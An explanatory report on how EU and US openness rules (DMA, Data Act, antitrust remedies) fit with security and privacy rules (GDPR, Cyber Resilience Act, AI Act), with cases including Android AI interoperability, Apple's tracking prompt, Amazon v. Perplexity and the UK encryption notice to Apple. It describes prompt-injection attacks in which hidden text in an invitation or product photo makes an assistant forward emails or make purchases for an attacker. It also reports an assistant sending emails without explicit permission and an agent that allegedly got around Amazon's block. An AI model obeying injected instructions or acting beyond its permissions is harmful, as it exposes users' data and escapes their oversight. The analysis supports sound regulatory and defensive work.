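# Reconciling openness and security rules in AI regulation

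## What openness and security rules require

Large technology companies have two kinds of legal duty that often apply to the same product. An openness mandate is a duty to give others access to a system, its functions, its data or information about it. A security mandate is a duty to protect systems, personal data or AI models against misuse, attack or leakage. In the European Union, for example, the maker of a phone's operating system may have to let rival software use the microphone and screen, but it must also protect recordings and screen contents from unauthorized access.

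"Openness" and "security" describe individual duties rather than whole statutes, and one paragraph of a law can contain both. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), or DMA, requires the largest search engines to give their competitors records of what people searched for and clicked on. The next sentence of the same paragraph requires them to anonymise any personal data in those records.

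Access takes two main forms, interoperability and data access. Interoperability lets one company's product work with another's and use its functions. A translation app needs it to listen through a phone's microphone. Data access lets a company obtain information that another company holds, whether or not their products connect. A small search engine needs it to learn from Google's click records.

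An AI assistant, such as Google's Gemini or OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a service that answers a user's requests and can act for the user in other apps or on websites. It usually needs both forms of access. Data protection authorities tend to use the wider term "AI agent". *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal.

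### The laws that recur

The DMA binds gatekeepers, companies that the European Commission (the EU's executive) has designated because businesses depend on them to reach customers. The law presumes that a company qualifies if it has a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and runs a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. Bundesnetzagentur's *Data access and data use* lists the first six gatekeepers as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Among other duties, gatekeepers must open their operating systems to rival services and let users take their data elsewhere. The Commission enforces the DMA itself. It can also issue a specification decision, which is binding and spells out how a gatekeeper must meet a duty but imposes no fine.

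The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, binds nearly every organisation that handles personal data, from a dentist's practice to Google. Its main duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, has fewer duties. Both must keep personal data secure, and a controller must also have a lawful reason for using the data and collect no more than it needs. National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB).

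The Data Act has applied since September 2025 and binds companies that hold data from connected products such as cars, fridges and bulldozers. According to the European Commission's *Data Act explained*, users can obtain, free of charge, the data they generate or have the company send it to a third party other than a gatekeeper. The company and the user may agree to limit sharing that would undermine the product's legal security requirements and seriously endanger people. National authorities enforce this law too.

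Two further laws deal with cybersecurity. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of hardware and software to design, update and maintain their products so as to protect users. Their duty to report security problems began on 11 September 2026, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* pages give 11 December 2027 as the start date for the rest. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act. NIS2, a directive that each member state has to turn into national law, covers organisations rather than products. According to the European Commission's *NIS2 Directive* overview, medium-sized and large entities in 18 critical sectors, including energy, health care, finance and digital infrastructure, must manage cyber risks and notify national authorities of significant incidents. The Commission opened infringement procedures against 23 member states for missing the October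 2024 deadline to turn the directive into national law.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It binds companies that provide AI systems and models and, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, those that deploy, import or distribute AI systems. It bans some practices and requires providers to document general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce risks of large-scale harm. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce most of the others. A July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

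In the United States, courts and sector regulators have imposed most duties to open up. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission brings an antitrust case, and if the court finds that the company broke competition law, a judge decides what it must do, which can include sharing data with rivals. The remedy binds only that company. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, contrasts this case-by-case enforcement, which can take a decade to produce a remedy, with the DMA's duties, which apply in advance. Sector rules bind everyone in a line of business. In health care, the 21st Century Cures Act bars hospitals and makers of medical-records software from blocking the exchange of patient records, while the HIPAA Security Rule requires hospitals and insurers to protect the same records. The Department of Health and Human Services enforces both.

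### One request to move a meeting

Suppose someone with a phone running Google's Android asks another company's AI assistant to rearrange a meeting. According to *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI* (Bologa, 2026), the assistant may need to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply.

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires a gatekeeper to give other providers free and effective interoperability with the same operating system features that its own services can use. Gemini can already act inside other apps on an Android phone, so rivals are entitled to the same. The duty applies to Android, the system through which an assistant reaches Gmail and Google Calendar. The European Commission has not designated those two services themselves. In July 2026 the Commission adopted a specification decision on 11 Android features, and its *Alphabet specification proceedings* page gives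 "schedule a meeting" as an example of what rival assistants must be able to do. Google has appealed the decision.

The Data Act is barely relevant here. It covers data generated when someone operates a connected product through an assistant, so it would apply if the user asked the assistant to turn down the heating in the meeting room. It does not cover an assistant's other work.

The main restriction comes from the GDPR, which applies at every step. An inbox contains information about people who never chose the assistant, such as colleagues who wrote and clients who were copied. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* reports the Spanish authority's warning that uncontrolled access to email accounts and meeting notes may breach the rule on data minimisation, because the agent can draw on far more than the task requires. Calendar data is also subject to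 the principle of purpose limitation, which the Data Protection Commission's *Principles of Data Protection* explains. The assistant may use a hospital appointment to see that Thursday morning is taken, but its provider may not then use that entry for an incompatible purpose such as building an advertising profile.

The assistant acts on the world when it sends the reply. The law firm Freshfields points out that one instruction to reschedule client meetings can set off a chain of calendar lookups, searches and outgoing messages with no human decision at any step. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from their account without explicit permission after they told it simply to "continue".

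Security duties apply because the email may be hostile. Prompt injection is text hidden in material an AI assistant reads, which tricks it into following someone else's instructions. A meeting invitation could contain a line in white type on a white background telling the assistant to forward the user's last twenty messages to a stranger. The attack works because the developer's instructions and the email's contents arrive in one prompt, and current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside it, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* quotes the agency's view that developers may never be able to eliminate such attacks entirely. An assistant that can send messages as well as read them is more useful to an attacker,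 because it provides a way to get the data out.

Google must therefore open Android, and Article 8(1) of the DMA requires it to ensure that its compliance measures respect the GDPR and cybersecurity law. Article 6(7) allows strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the system's integrity. For some of the 11 features, Google may require third parties to be certified as meeting set conditions before their assistants get access.

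The DMA does not lift the assistant provider's own duties under the GDPR and the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the provider may be a controller or a processor. Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD* explains that its role depends on how each service in the chain uses the data, and that controllers stay responsible for the result. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has also required the provider to tell users that they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office checks this if the same company supplies both the assistant and the model, while a national authority usually does so if a start-up builds its assistant on someone else's model.

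An assistant that users install as an app is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* pages, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. It must then send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. NIS2 also applies to providers that are large enough and operate in one of its listed sectors.

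### Why one company receives opposing demands

These laws have different aims. The DMA's stated purpose is to make markets contestable and fair, so it treats a closed system as the problem. The GDPR protects people when others use their data, and the two cybersecurity laws deal with attacks and failures. Under the GDPR and the cybersecurity laws, each new party with access is a new risk to manage.

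The GDPR and the DMA also come from different years and different drafters. Viviane Reding, then the EU's justice commissioner, presented the proposal for the GDPR in January 2012. Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton, the commissioners for competition and the internal market, presented the DMA in December 2020. The EU adopted the DMA in September 2022, eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The DMA defines a "virtual assistant" as software that processes requests and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls devices, but the assistants of the time mostly set timers and played music. Neither law's drafters had much reason to think about software that reads and answers email.

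Enforcement is just as scattered. A rival that cannot access the calendar complains to the Commission, while a user whose assistant read too much mail complains to a national data protection authority, which has no mandate to keep markets open. The European Commission's *Consultation on joint guidelines on the interplay between DMA and GDPR* describes the two laws as "independent regulatory frameworks with complementary objectives". The Commission and the EDPB have drafted joint guidance on how to comply with both, which they expected to adopt in the last quarter of 2026. The EDPB is also preparing joint guidance with the AI Office on the AI Act and data protection law.

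Laws with opposing aims can still have compatible requirements. A company can often obey both laws at some cost, but whether it can must be settled case by case.

### How openness can protect users

Access can also serve security and privacy. Bologa argues that users may be stuck with a provider whose data practices they distrust. A rival might process their information on the phone, collect less of it or make the privacy settings easier to understand, but it can compete only if it has access to the same calendar and tools. Similarly, the Commission expects shared search data to help privacy-focused search engines, among others.

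The gain is not guaranteed, because a new provider may be worse than the old one. As Bologa notes, a company can keep data perfectly secure and still collect more than it needs, so a secure assistant can still fail to protect privacy.

Gatekeepers that raise security objections also have a commercial interest in them, because a closed system keeps competitors out. Apple announced in June 2026 that it would not launch its new Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the DMA. In BNN Bloomberg's *Google and Apple are clashing with the EU* (2026), experts agreed that outside access to the two companies' operating systems could endanger users, but some doubted that privacy was Google's main reason for resisting. Both views can be right, so a company's commercial interest is a reason to test its objection but doesn't settle whether the objection is valid.

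### Where AI meets the problem

The first of the four areas is access to devices. Developers of assistants like the one in the meeting example want their products to be able to see and do what the phone maker's own assistant can.

The second is access to data. Another decision of July 2026 requires Google to share search data from January 2027, and the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) confirms that AI chatbots with search functions may receive it. More detailed records are more useful to a competitor, but they also make re-identification (working out which person a supposedly anonymous record belongs to) easier.

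The third is information about incidents. A prompt report of a flaw or an AI failure lets others defend themselves, but it can also show attackers what to target. The Cyber Resilience Act partly addresses this risk: in exceptional circumstances, the national response team that first receives a report may delay sharing it with its counterparts in other countries.

The fourth is access to models. Providers of general-purpose models have to give documentation to the companies that build on them. The AI Office can demand access to the most advanced models to evaluate them. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page lists this power alongside fines of up to 3% of global turnover and requests to withdraw a model from the market. Some developers go much further than any law requires and publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone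 can download and run. Researchers and smaller companies can then study and adapt these models freely, but a later order to withdraw one would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

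## Testing whether two duties really conflict

A company that resists an openness mandate often argues that obeying it would mean breaking a security mandate. Sometimes it would, and the two duties truly conflict. More often they are in tension, meaning the company can meet both, but meeting one makes the other costlier or less effective. Sometimes the security claim is a pretext that mainly protects the company's market position.

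The first step is to sort apparent conflicts into tensions, true conflicts and pretexts, because each needs a different remedy. Better design can ease a tension. In a true conflict, which design cannot remove, someone with authority has to decide which duty gives way. A pretext calls for enforcement. Because one product can contain both a real protection and a self-serving one, it is safer to classify individual features than whole products or companies.

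### Four questions

Anyone checking a claimed conflict can ask four questions, in this order:

1. Does a law require the protective measure? The answer lies in the text of the law, including its exceptions. If no law requires the measure, there is no true conflict, though the company may still have good reasons for it.
2. Would a less restrictive design protect as well? If so, the company can meet both duties and the case is at most a tension. If every design that satisfies one law breaks the other, the conflict is true.
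3. Does the company apply the measure to its own services? If it exempts itself, it should be able to point to a difference in risk.
4. Can an outsider verify the risk? A regulator, a court's expert or an independent researcher should be able to repeat the attack or inspect the evidence, such as Google's test of whether search records could be traced to people.

The law and the available designs determine whether a conflict exists. Equal treatment and outside checks come later because they only help show how far to trust the company's account.

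### Apple's tracking prompt

Since April 2021, apps on iPhones and iPads have had to show a prompt called App Tracking Transparency before they combine a user's data with other companies' data for advertising. If the user agrees, Apple releases an identifier that lets advertisers recognise the same device across different companies' apps. Germany's competition authority found no other technical method that worked as well, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Apple was therefore limiting other companies' access to data, citing privacy as the reason, while competition law forbids a dominant company from favouring its own business.

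No law required Apple's prompt, so there was no true conflict between duties. App publishers often need consent under data protection law, but they collect it through their own forms. Germany's data protection authorities welcomed the prompt, noting that some publishers break the law, but did not consider it necessary under data protection law. The prompt can still be legitimate, and Andreas Mundt, the president of the competition authority, said Apple may protect users beyond the legal minimum.

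The problem was the system's design, which made publishers that needed both kinds of consent ask the same person twice for partly the same permission. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for how it ran the system between April 2021 and July 2023, finding that the system was needlessly complex and put smaller publishers at a disadvantage. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 over the same double request.

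Germany chose a redesign of Apple's prompt over a fine, and the new design shows that a less restrictive version was possible. Publishers may now merge the two requests into one prompt, where a refusal counts for both. They get up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, instead of the one or two sentences Apple used to allow. Publishers that link Apple's prompt to a separate consent form are not allowed to show the prompt to someone who has just refused on the form.

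Apple also treated itself differently, asking for consent to its own personalised advertising through a separate prompt that had no warning hand symbol and did not use the word "tracking". *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who noticed that Apple put the refusal button at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps and at the bottom of its own. In February 2025 the Bundeskartellamt, the German competition authority, gave its preliminary view that Apple's rules might amount to self-preferencing.

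Apple argues that the system gives users more privacy than the law demands, and it rejects the German assessment entirely. The two kinds of advertising do differ, since Apple uses data from its own services and does not combine it with other companies' data. That difference could justify different wording, but it is harder to see how it justifies reversing the order of the buttons.

Apple's commercial interest is more complicated than its critics suggest. It often takes a commission when users pay for an app but generally gets no share of an app's advertising revenue, so it would gain if publishers charged users instead of showing ads. PPC Land reports that a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler compared Apple's App Store with Google Play and found that the system made apps only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price. But Apple also sells advertising, and that business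 could benefit whether or not publishers change their prices.

The German proceeding ended in August 2026 without a finding that Apple had broken the law. Apple has four months from receiving the decision to make the changes, so the deadline is around mid-December 2026. Its commitments last seven years from then, under an independent trustee, and apply only to users in Germany. Investigations in Romania and Poland were still open in August. Judged by the four questions, Apple had resolved the tension in its own favour. The design did protect privacy, but parts of it served Apple more than they served privacy.

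### Amazon and Perplexity's shopping agent

In 2025, the AI start-up Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in assistant that can shop on a website for the user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the Amazon store, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

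Neither Amazon nor Perplexity argued that the law required Amazon to block shopping agents or to admit them, so their dispute was not strictly a conflict between two duties. But Amazon defended blocking them largely on security grounds, and companies would make the same argument against a law that required access.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) argued that Perplexity's Comet browser posed security risks. Researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet's assistant through prompt injection and steal data. Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords and payment details but disclaimed responsibility for their security. Comet also identified itself as Google's Chrome browser, which made it harder for Amazon to monitor for problems. The letter alleges that after Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within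 24 hours that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the assistant identified itself.

Perplexity answered that the user, not Perplexity, was visiting Amazon, much like a shopper whose Safari browser fills in their address at checkout. It said it had dealt with the security risks and that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce them. It also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a rival that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) recounts.

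Educated Guesswork's technical blog post *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* favours the user's right to choose their own software, but accepts that prompt injection is a real problem. An attack might come from another website, which browser makers could in principle limit by isolating sites from one another. It might also sit in Amazon's own pages, for example in a product photo, which is much harder to stop because the assistant has to read the page to shop. Either attack could lead the assistant to buy things for the attacker or post fake reviews.

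But the author doubts that this explains the lawsuit. Ordinary browser flaws can do as much damage, and card fraud is easier. Amazon's complaint that Comet "degraded" the shopping experience has little to do with security. An assistant can ignore the sponsored products that sellers pay Amazon to display. Posing as Chrome is also less suspicious than it sounds, because the browsers Brave and Vivaldi often do it too, as many websites work badly with unfamiliar browsers.

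A less restrictive design would have agents identify themselves and let Amazon monitor them and block those that misbehave. Amazon asks for this identification, but it also claims the right to refuse any agent it can identify. An agent that identifies itself may therefore lose all access, which gives its maker a reason to disguise it. Identification would work as a compromise only if something limited Amazon's grounds for refusal.

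Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. Any model that reads sellers' listings can be exposed to a malicious one, so Amazon would need to show that its agents handle such listings better than Comet does. Amazon can fairly argue that it can test and correct its own software but not a competitor's.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. The Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended her order during the appeal and overturned it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote that the user gained access to Amazon's computers, using Perplexity's assistant as a tool. He called Amazon's evidence of cyber risk weak because only one of its expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site was not Amazon's.

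Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Perplexity won the argument about hacking law, but the ruling is narrow and does not give it a right to enter Amazon's store. The ruling concerns a preliminary injunction and the meaning of "access" in two anti-hacking laws, and it leaves Amazon free to control agents through the terms its customers accept. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint relying on contract law on 21 September 2026. Amazon had just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, saying that Muse does not identify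 itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant can use passwords without seeing them.

### OpenAI's deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. ChatGPT's records could show how often it reproduced the newspaper's articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. In this case a court imposed the duty that favoured access, and deletion was the protective measure.

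OpenAI had told users that it would erase deleted chats within 30 days. But its policy made exceptions for data it had to keep for legal or security reasons and for chats it had already stripped of identifying details. Obeying the court therefore did not break the promise as written, though it surely surprised many people who had relied on the promise.

The GDPR posed a harder problem. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. OpenAI could plausibly have used that exception for chats about news articles, but the argument is much less convincing for millions of conversations about illness or divorce that had no bearing on the lawsuit. A second exception covers legal obligations, but only those under the law of the EU or a member state, so an American order does not qualify by itself. In a 1987 case involving the French company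 Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that judges can order a party to produce evidence even where a foreign statute forbids it, after weighing the interests of both countries. OpenAI may therefore have faced a true conflict for some European users, though the American rulings did not settle whether it had.

One reason to act quickly was that the plaintiffs suspected people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their chats, and nobody could check that once the chats were gone. OpenAI had its own interest in deletion, since fewer records meant less potential evidence against it, but its users still had a real privacy interest.

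The court first narrowed the order by excluding ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. In June 2025 District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection to the rest. On 9 October 2025 Judge Wang approved an agreement between the parties that ended, as of 26 September, the general duty to preserve new logs. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the plaintiffs had singled out.

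The separate dispute over what OpenAI had to hand over suggests a less restrictive design. In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026. The sample covered December 2022 to November 2024, so all of it predated the preservation order. The plaintiffs could evidently answer many of their questions from a limited sample, but they could not learn from it what users had already deleted, which was the worry behind the preservation order. To address that worry, the court could have ordered OpenAI to save a random share of deleted chats and strip out the names.

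### The UK's order to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the government to serve a company with a technical capability notice, which can require the company to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. The company must not reveal that the notice exists. On 7 February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had served such a notice on Apple the previous month.

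The notice concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that extends end-to-end encryption to iCloud backups, photos and notes. With the setting on, only the user's devices hold the keys, so Apple cannot read the data. According to the report, the government wanted access to the data of users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in the UK on 21 February and said existing users there would have to turn it off. It also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. In April the tribunal refused the government's request to keep even the basic details of the case secret.

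Data protection law does not clearly require a setting like Apple's, which prevented even Apple from reading a user's backup. Article 32 of the GDPR, which the UK has kept in its own law, requires security appropriate to the risk and gives encryption as an example, but it does not specify that the provider must be unable to read the data. Apple could therefore withdraw the setting without obviously breaking that rule.

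American consumer law created a sharper problem. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, warned Apple and other technology companies that they might be deceiving Americans if they promised strong encryption and then weakened it for a foreign government. Apple could avoid deceiving its customers by telling them, but British law forbade it to disclose the notice. Because the notice was secret and applied worldwide, it came close to creating a true conflict, in which Apple could not both build the access and honestly describe its product to customers in the United States.

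Better design cannot resolve this conflict. If Apple can unlock a backup when a government asks, the user is no longer the only one with a key, and anyone who steals or misuses Apple's means of access can get in too. The government could make the order less restrictive only by applying it to fewer people. Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, said in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But on 1 October the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had served a new notice in September, limited to British users.

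Apple's position doesn't look like a pretext, because the setting shuts Apple out along with everyone else. Privacy does help Apple sell phones, so its motive is partly commercial. Cryptographers can examine how the encryption works, but they can't check the government's case for access because it is secret, so the fourth question counts against the government here.

The narrower notice reduced the conflict with American law but left the main issue unresolved. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds the UK. The British government could reply that a judge must approve its notices, a safeguard the Russian system lacked in practice. It is also unclear whether Apple, once it had built a way to access the data,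 could limit its use to British accounts or refuse another country's request for the same access. At the end of 2025, new users in the UK still could not turn on Advanced Data Protection.

### How the test goes wrong

A careful reviewer can still accept a pretext, most easily by confirming that a risk exists and looking no further. Some app publishers did misuse personal data, which made Apple's whole system look justified, including the parts that did nothing about misuse. Publishers worked under Apple's rules for the almost four years between the launch of the prompt and the French fine. Reviewers can avoid this mistake by asking what each restriction adds. For example, a warning about data use might protect someone, but a second request for the same permission probably does not.

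Equal treatment can also mislead. A company may apply a rule to itself because it loses nothing by doing so. Apple does not need the advertising identifier, so it could have shown the same prompt to users of its own apps and still kept its data advantage. The reviewer has to compare a rule's effects as well as its wording.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real risk because the company raising it profits from doing so. Amazon wants shoppers to see its advertisements, but Comet is also vulnerable to prompt injection. The Ninth Circuit had reason to discount examples from other sites when it weighed the harm to Amazon, but the absence of a recorded attack on Amazon is weak evidence that none will occur. A technique that works on one website can often be adapted to another, and an agent that hides its identity makes attacks harder for the site to trace.

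Critics in Germany think the competition authority made this second mistake with Apple. In *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, a commentary on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org, Reuter (2026) argues that the settlement weakens a protection that worked, to users' clear disadvantage. His colleague Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated consent requests. Mundt has said that the authority does not want to raise consent rates and that refusing must be as easy as agreeing. Whether the new prompt achieves that will depend on how publishers use their 4,000 characters.

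Those who complain about a security measure have interests too. Germany's advertising federation, ZAW (2026), welcomed the core of the decision and said it gives affected companies a substantial basis for claiming damages from Apple. The advertisers' losses are as much a reason to examine their claims about competition as Apple's profits are to examine its claims about privacy.

The first question, about legal requirements, can also mislead a reviewer, because a "no" shows only that the company had a choice. Laws tend to set a minimum and to lag behind technology. No law required Apple to offer Advanced Data Protection, yet few measures in these four cases protect data better.

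A company that publishes a working attack to prove a risk may help criminals use it, so the proof sometimes has to go to a regulator or a court's expert in confidence. Proof may also take months that the parties do not have. In the meantime, the reviewer should consider which error would be easier to undo. Leaked emails cannot be made private again, whereas a regulator can readmit a rival that it wrongly kept out, though a small company may not survive the wait. When the evidence is weak and the possible harm is permanent, a narrow restriction with a fixed end date is easier to defend than full access or an indefinite ban.

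## Deciding which authority settles a conflict

Once two duties are found to conflict, a company or reviewer needs to know who may interpret each law and what happens when two authorities examine the same conduct. Otherwise, the company may work out a compromise with one regulator that another then rejects.

Formally, the European Commission interprets the DMA, while national data protection authorities and their joint board, the EDPB, interpret the GDPR. If a company handles data across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment takes the lead, which for Apple, Google and Meta is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The EU courts can overrule all of these bodies. But the DMA uses concepts from the GDPR, especially consent, so the Commission often cannot apply the DMA without also interpreting the GDPR.

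### Reading two laws together

The DMA and the GDPR are both EU regulations and have equal rank. In their draft guidelines on how the two laws fit together, the EDPB and European Commission (2025) conclude that authorities should interpret them compatibly, so that each can achieve its aims. They rely on *Malta v Commission* (2018), which involved one regulation that gave the public access to official documents and another that kept fisheries data confidential. Neither expressly took priority, so the EU's General Court held that the Commission had to apply each compatibly with the other.

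Under this rule, the DMA does not override the GDPR merely because it is newer, and a company cannot escape an access duty simply by pointing out that personal data is involved. Still, the two laws do not restrict each other in quite the same way. Article 8(1) of the DMA requires gatekeepers to comply with the GDPR when they give access, and CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta, wants the final guidelines to reaffirm "GDPR precedence". That goes further than the text, because although the GDPR rules out unlawful ways of giving access, the gatekeeper must still find a lawful one.

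In some places the DMA is stricter than the GDPR. Under the GDPR, most companies can use personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the effect on people. Article 5(2) of the DMA denies gatekeepers that option when they combine data from separate services. The Wolters Kluwer commentary *Great Expectations Placed on the Draft of the EDPB-EC's Joint Guidelines* treats the DMA here as a special law that overrides the general one, and criticises the draft for not settling whether it does. The question may matter little in practice, because a gatekeeper that asks for consent under the DMA does not breach the GDPR by doing so.

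### How the Meta case divided the work

To use Facebook, people had to accept terms that let its owner, Meta, collect data about what they did on its other services, such as Instagram, and on outside websites and apps that used Meta's business tools. The terms also let Meta link this data to their Facebook accounts, and Meta used the resulting profiles to target advertising. In February 2019 Germany's Bundeskartellamt prohibited Meta from collecting and linking the data of private users in Germany without their consent. It added that consent would not count if it was a condition of using Facebook.

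The Bundeskartellamt treated the terms as an abuse of Meta's dominant position. It reasoned largely that the GDPR did not justify the data collection, but it does not enforce the GDPR. Meta appealed. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf then asked the EU's top court whether a competition authority may find a GDPR breach, and whether it may do so while the lead data protection authority is investigating the same terms.

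*Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, allows a competition authority to find a breach of the GDPR under certain conditions. Nothing in the GDPR forbids such a finding. To prove an abuse, the authority has to show that a dominant company has departed from normal competition, and a breach of data protection law can be "a vital clue". The Court also accepted the Commission's point that access to personal data has become a significant part of competition between digital companies, so an authority that had to ignore the rules on such data would misjudge the market. However, the finding must be necessary to establish the abuse, and any order must rest on competition law, so the competition authority does not take over the data protection authority's job.

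In return, the competition authority must consult data protection authorities. EU law had no specific rule on how the two should work together, so the Court derived one from the principle of sincere cooperation in the EU treaties. The competition authority must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot depart from that ruling, but it can still draw its own conclusions under competition law.

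The competition authority must ask the data protection authority to cooperate if it is unsure what an earlier decision covers, if the data protection authority is already investigating, or if nobody is investigating but the competition authority believes the company is breaking the GDPR. The data protection authority must answer within a reasonable time. If it does not answer or has no objection, the competition authority may continue.

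The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German federal, Hamburg and Irish data protection authorities in October and November 2018. None was investigating similar facts, and none objected. The Court thought this appeared to be enough but left the final check to the judges in Düsseldorf. They never made it, because Meta withdrew its appeal in October 2024 after agreeing to a package of changes. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Facebook proceeding concluded* (2024), users can now keep their Facebook data separate from their Instagram data and from what Meta collects on other websites. Meta still combines usage data for security purposes whatever settings users choose, but only for a limited period fixed in advance.

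The rule about silence is sensible, since a slow authority could otherwise block a case indefinitely. It also means that a competition authority may be the first to interpret the GDPR for a new practice, before data protection authorities have reached a view. The case took more than five and a half years from prohibition to settlement. Even then, the Bundeskartellamt did not declare Meta's conduct lawful under other rules. It left the Commission to apply the DMA and the data protection authorities to judge whether users' consent was free.

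### When two authorities want to punish the same conduct

Regulators have since fined Meta under both laws over its advertising. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined it €390 million in January 2023 over its legal grounds for personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined it €200 million under the DMA because it made users choose between paying and letting it combine their data. The two fines concerned different versions of Meta's terms, but two authorities could easily fine a company over the same version, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids punishing anyone twice for the same offence.

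The Court of Justice explained how far that protection goes in its March 2022 *bpost* ruling. Belgium's postal regulator had fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discount system, and the competition authority later fined it about €37.4 million over the same system. The Court held that a second penalty can be lawful if the two laws pursue different legitimate aims and clear rules let the company predict that both may apply. The authorities must also coordinate their proceedings, conduct them close together in time and keep the combined penalty in proportion to the offence.

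A gatekeeper fined under the GDPR can therefore still be fined under the DMA. But a court may annul the second fine if the authorities acted many years apart or never communicated. This gives authorities a practical reason to coordinate, beyond consistency.

### Four ways of coordinating

Authorities can consult each other on a single case, publish joint guidelines, meet in a standing forum or supervise a remedy together. These methods differ mainly in whether they can handle a live dispute and whether the result is binding.

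Consultation on a single case deals with real facts and a real decision. The Meta ruling concerned a national authority, but *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*, a comment in *European Papers*, argues that the court's reasoning could extend to the Commission. The draft joint guidelines take the same view and require the Commission to consult if a DMA case requires it to examine compliance with the GDPR, normally by approaching the lead data protection authority. A data protection authority whose case depends on the DMA must consult the Commission. In the proceedings on Google's search data, the Commission asked the EDPB for comments, and the board's chair, Talus (2026), replied within three weeks.

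The draft repeats the Court's rule about silence but omits the rule that the consulting authority cannot depart from an existing decision. Wolters Kluwer's commentary concludes that a data protection authority's findings would not bind the Commission. If that is right, the Commission would have more freedom than the Bundeskartellamt had, and the Court's judgment offers no obvious reason for the difference. A company with a favourable GDPR decision should therefore not assume that the decision settles the DMA question.

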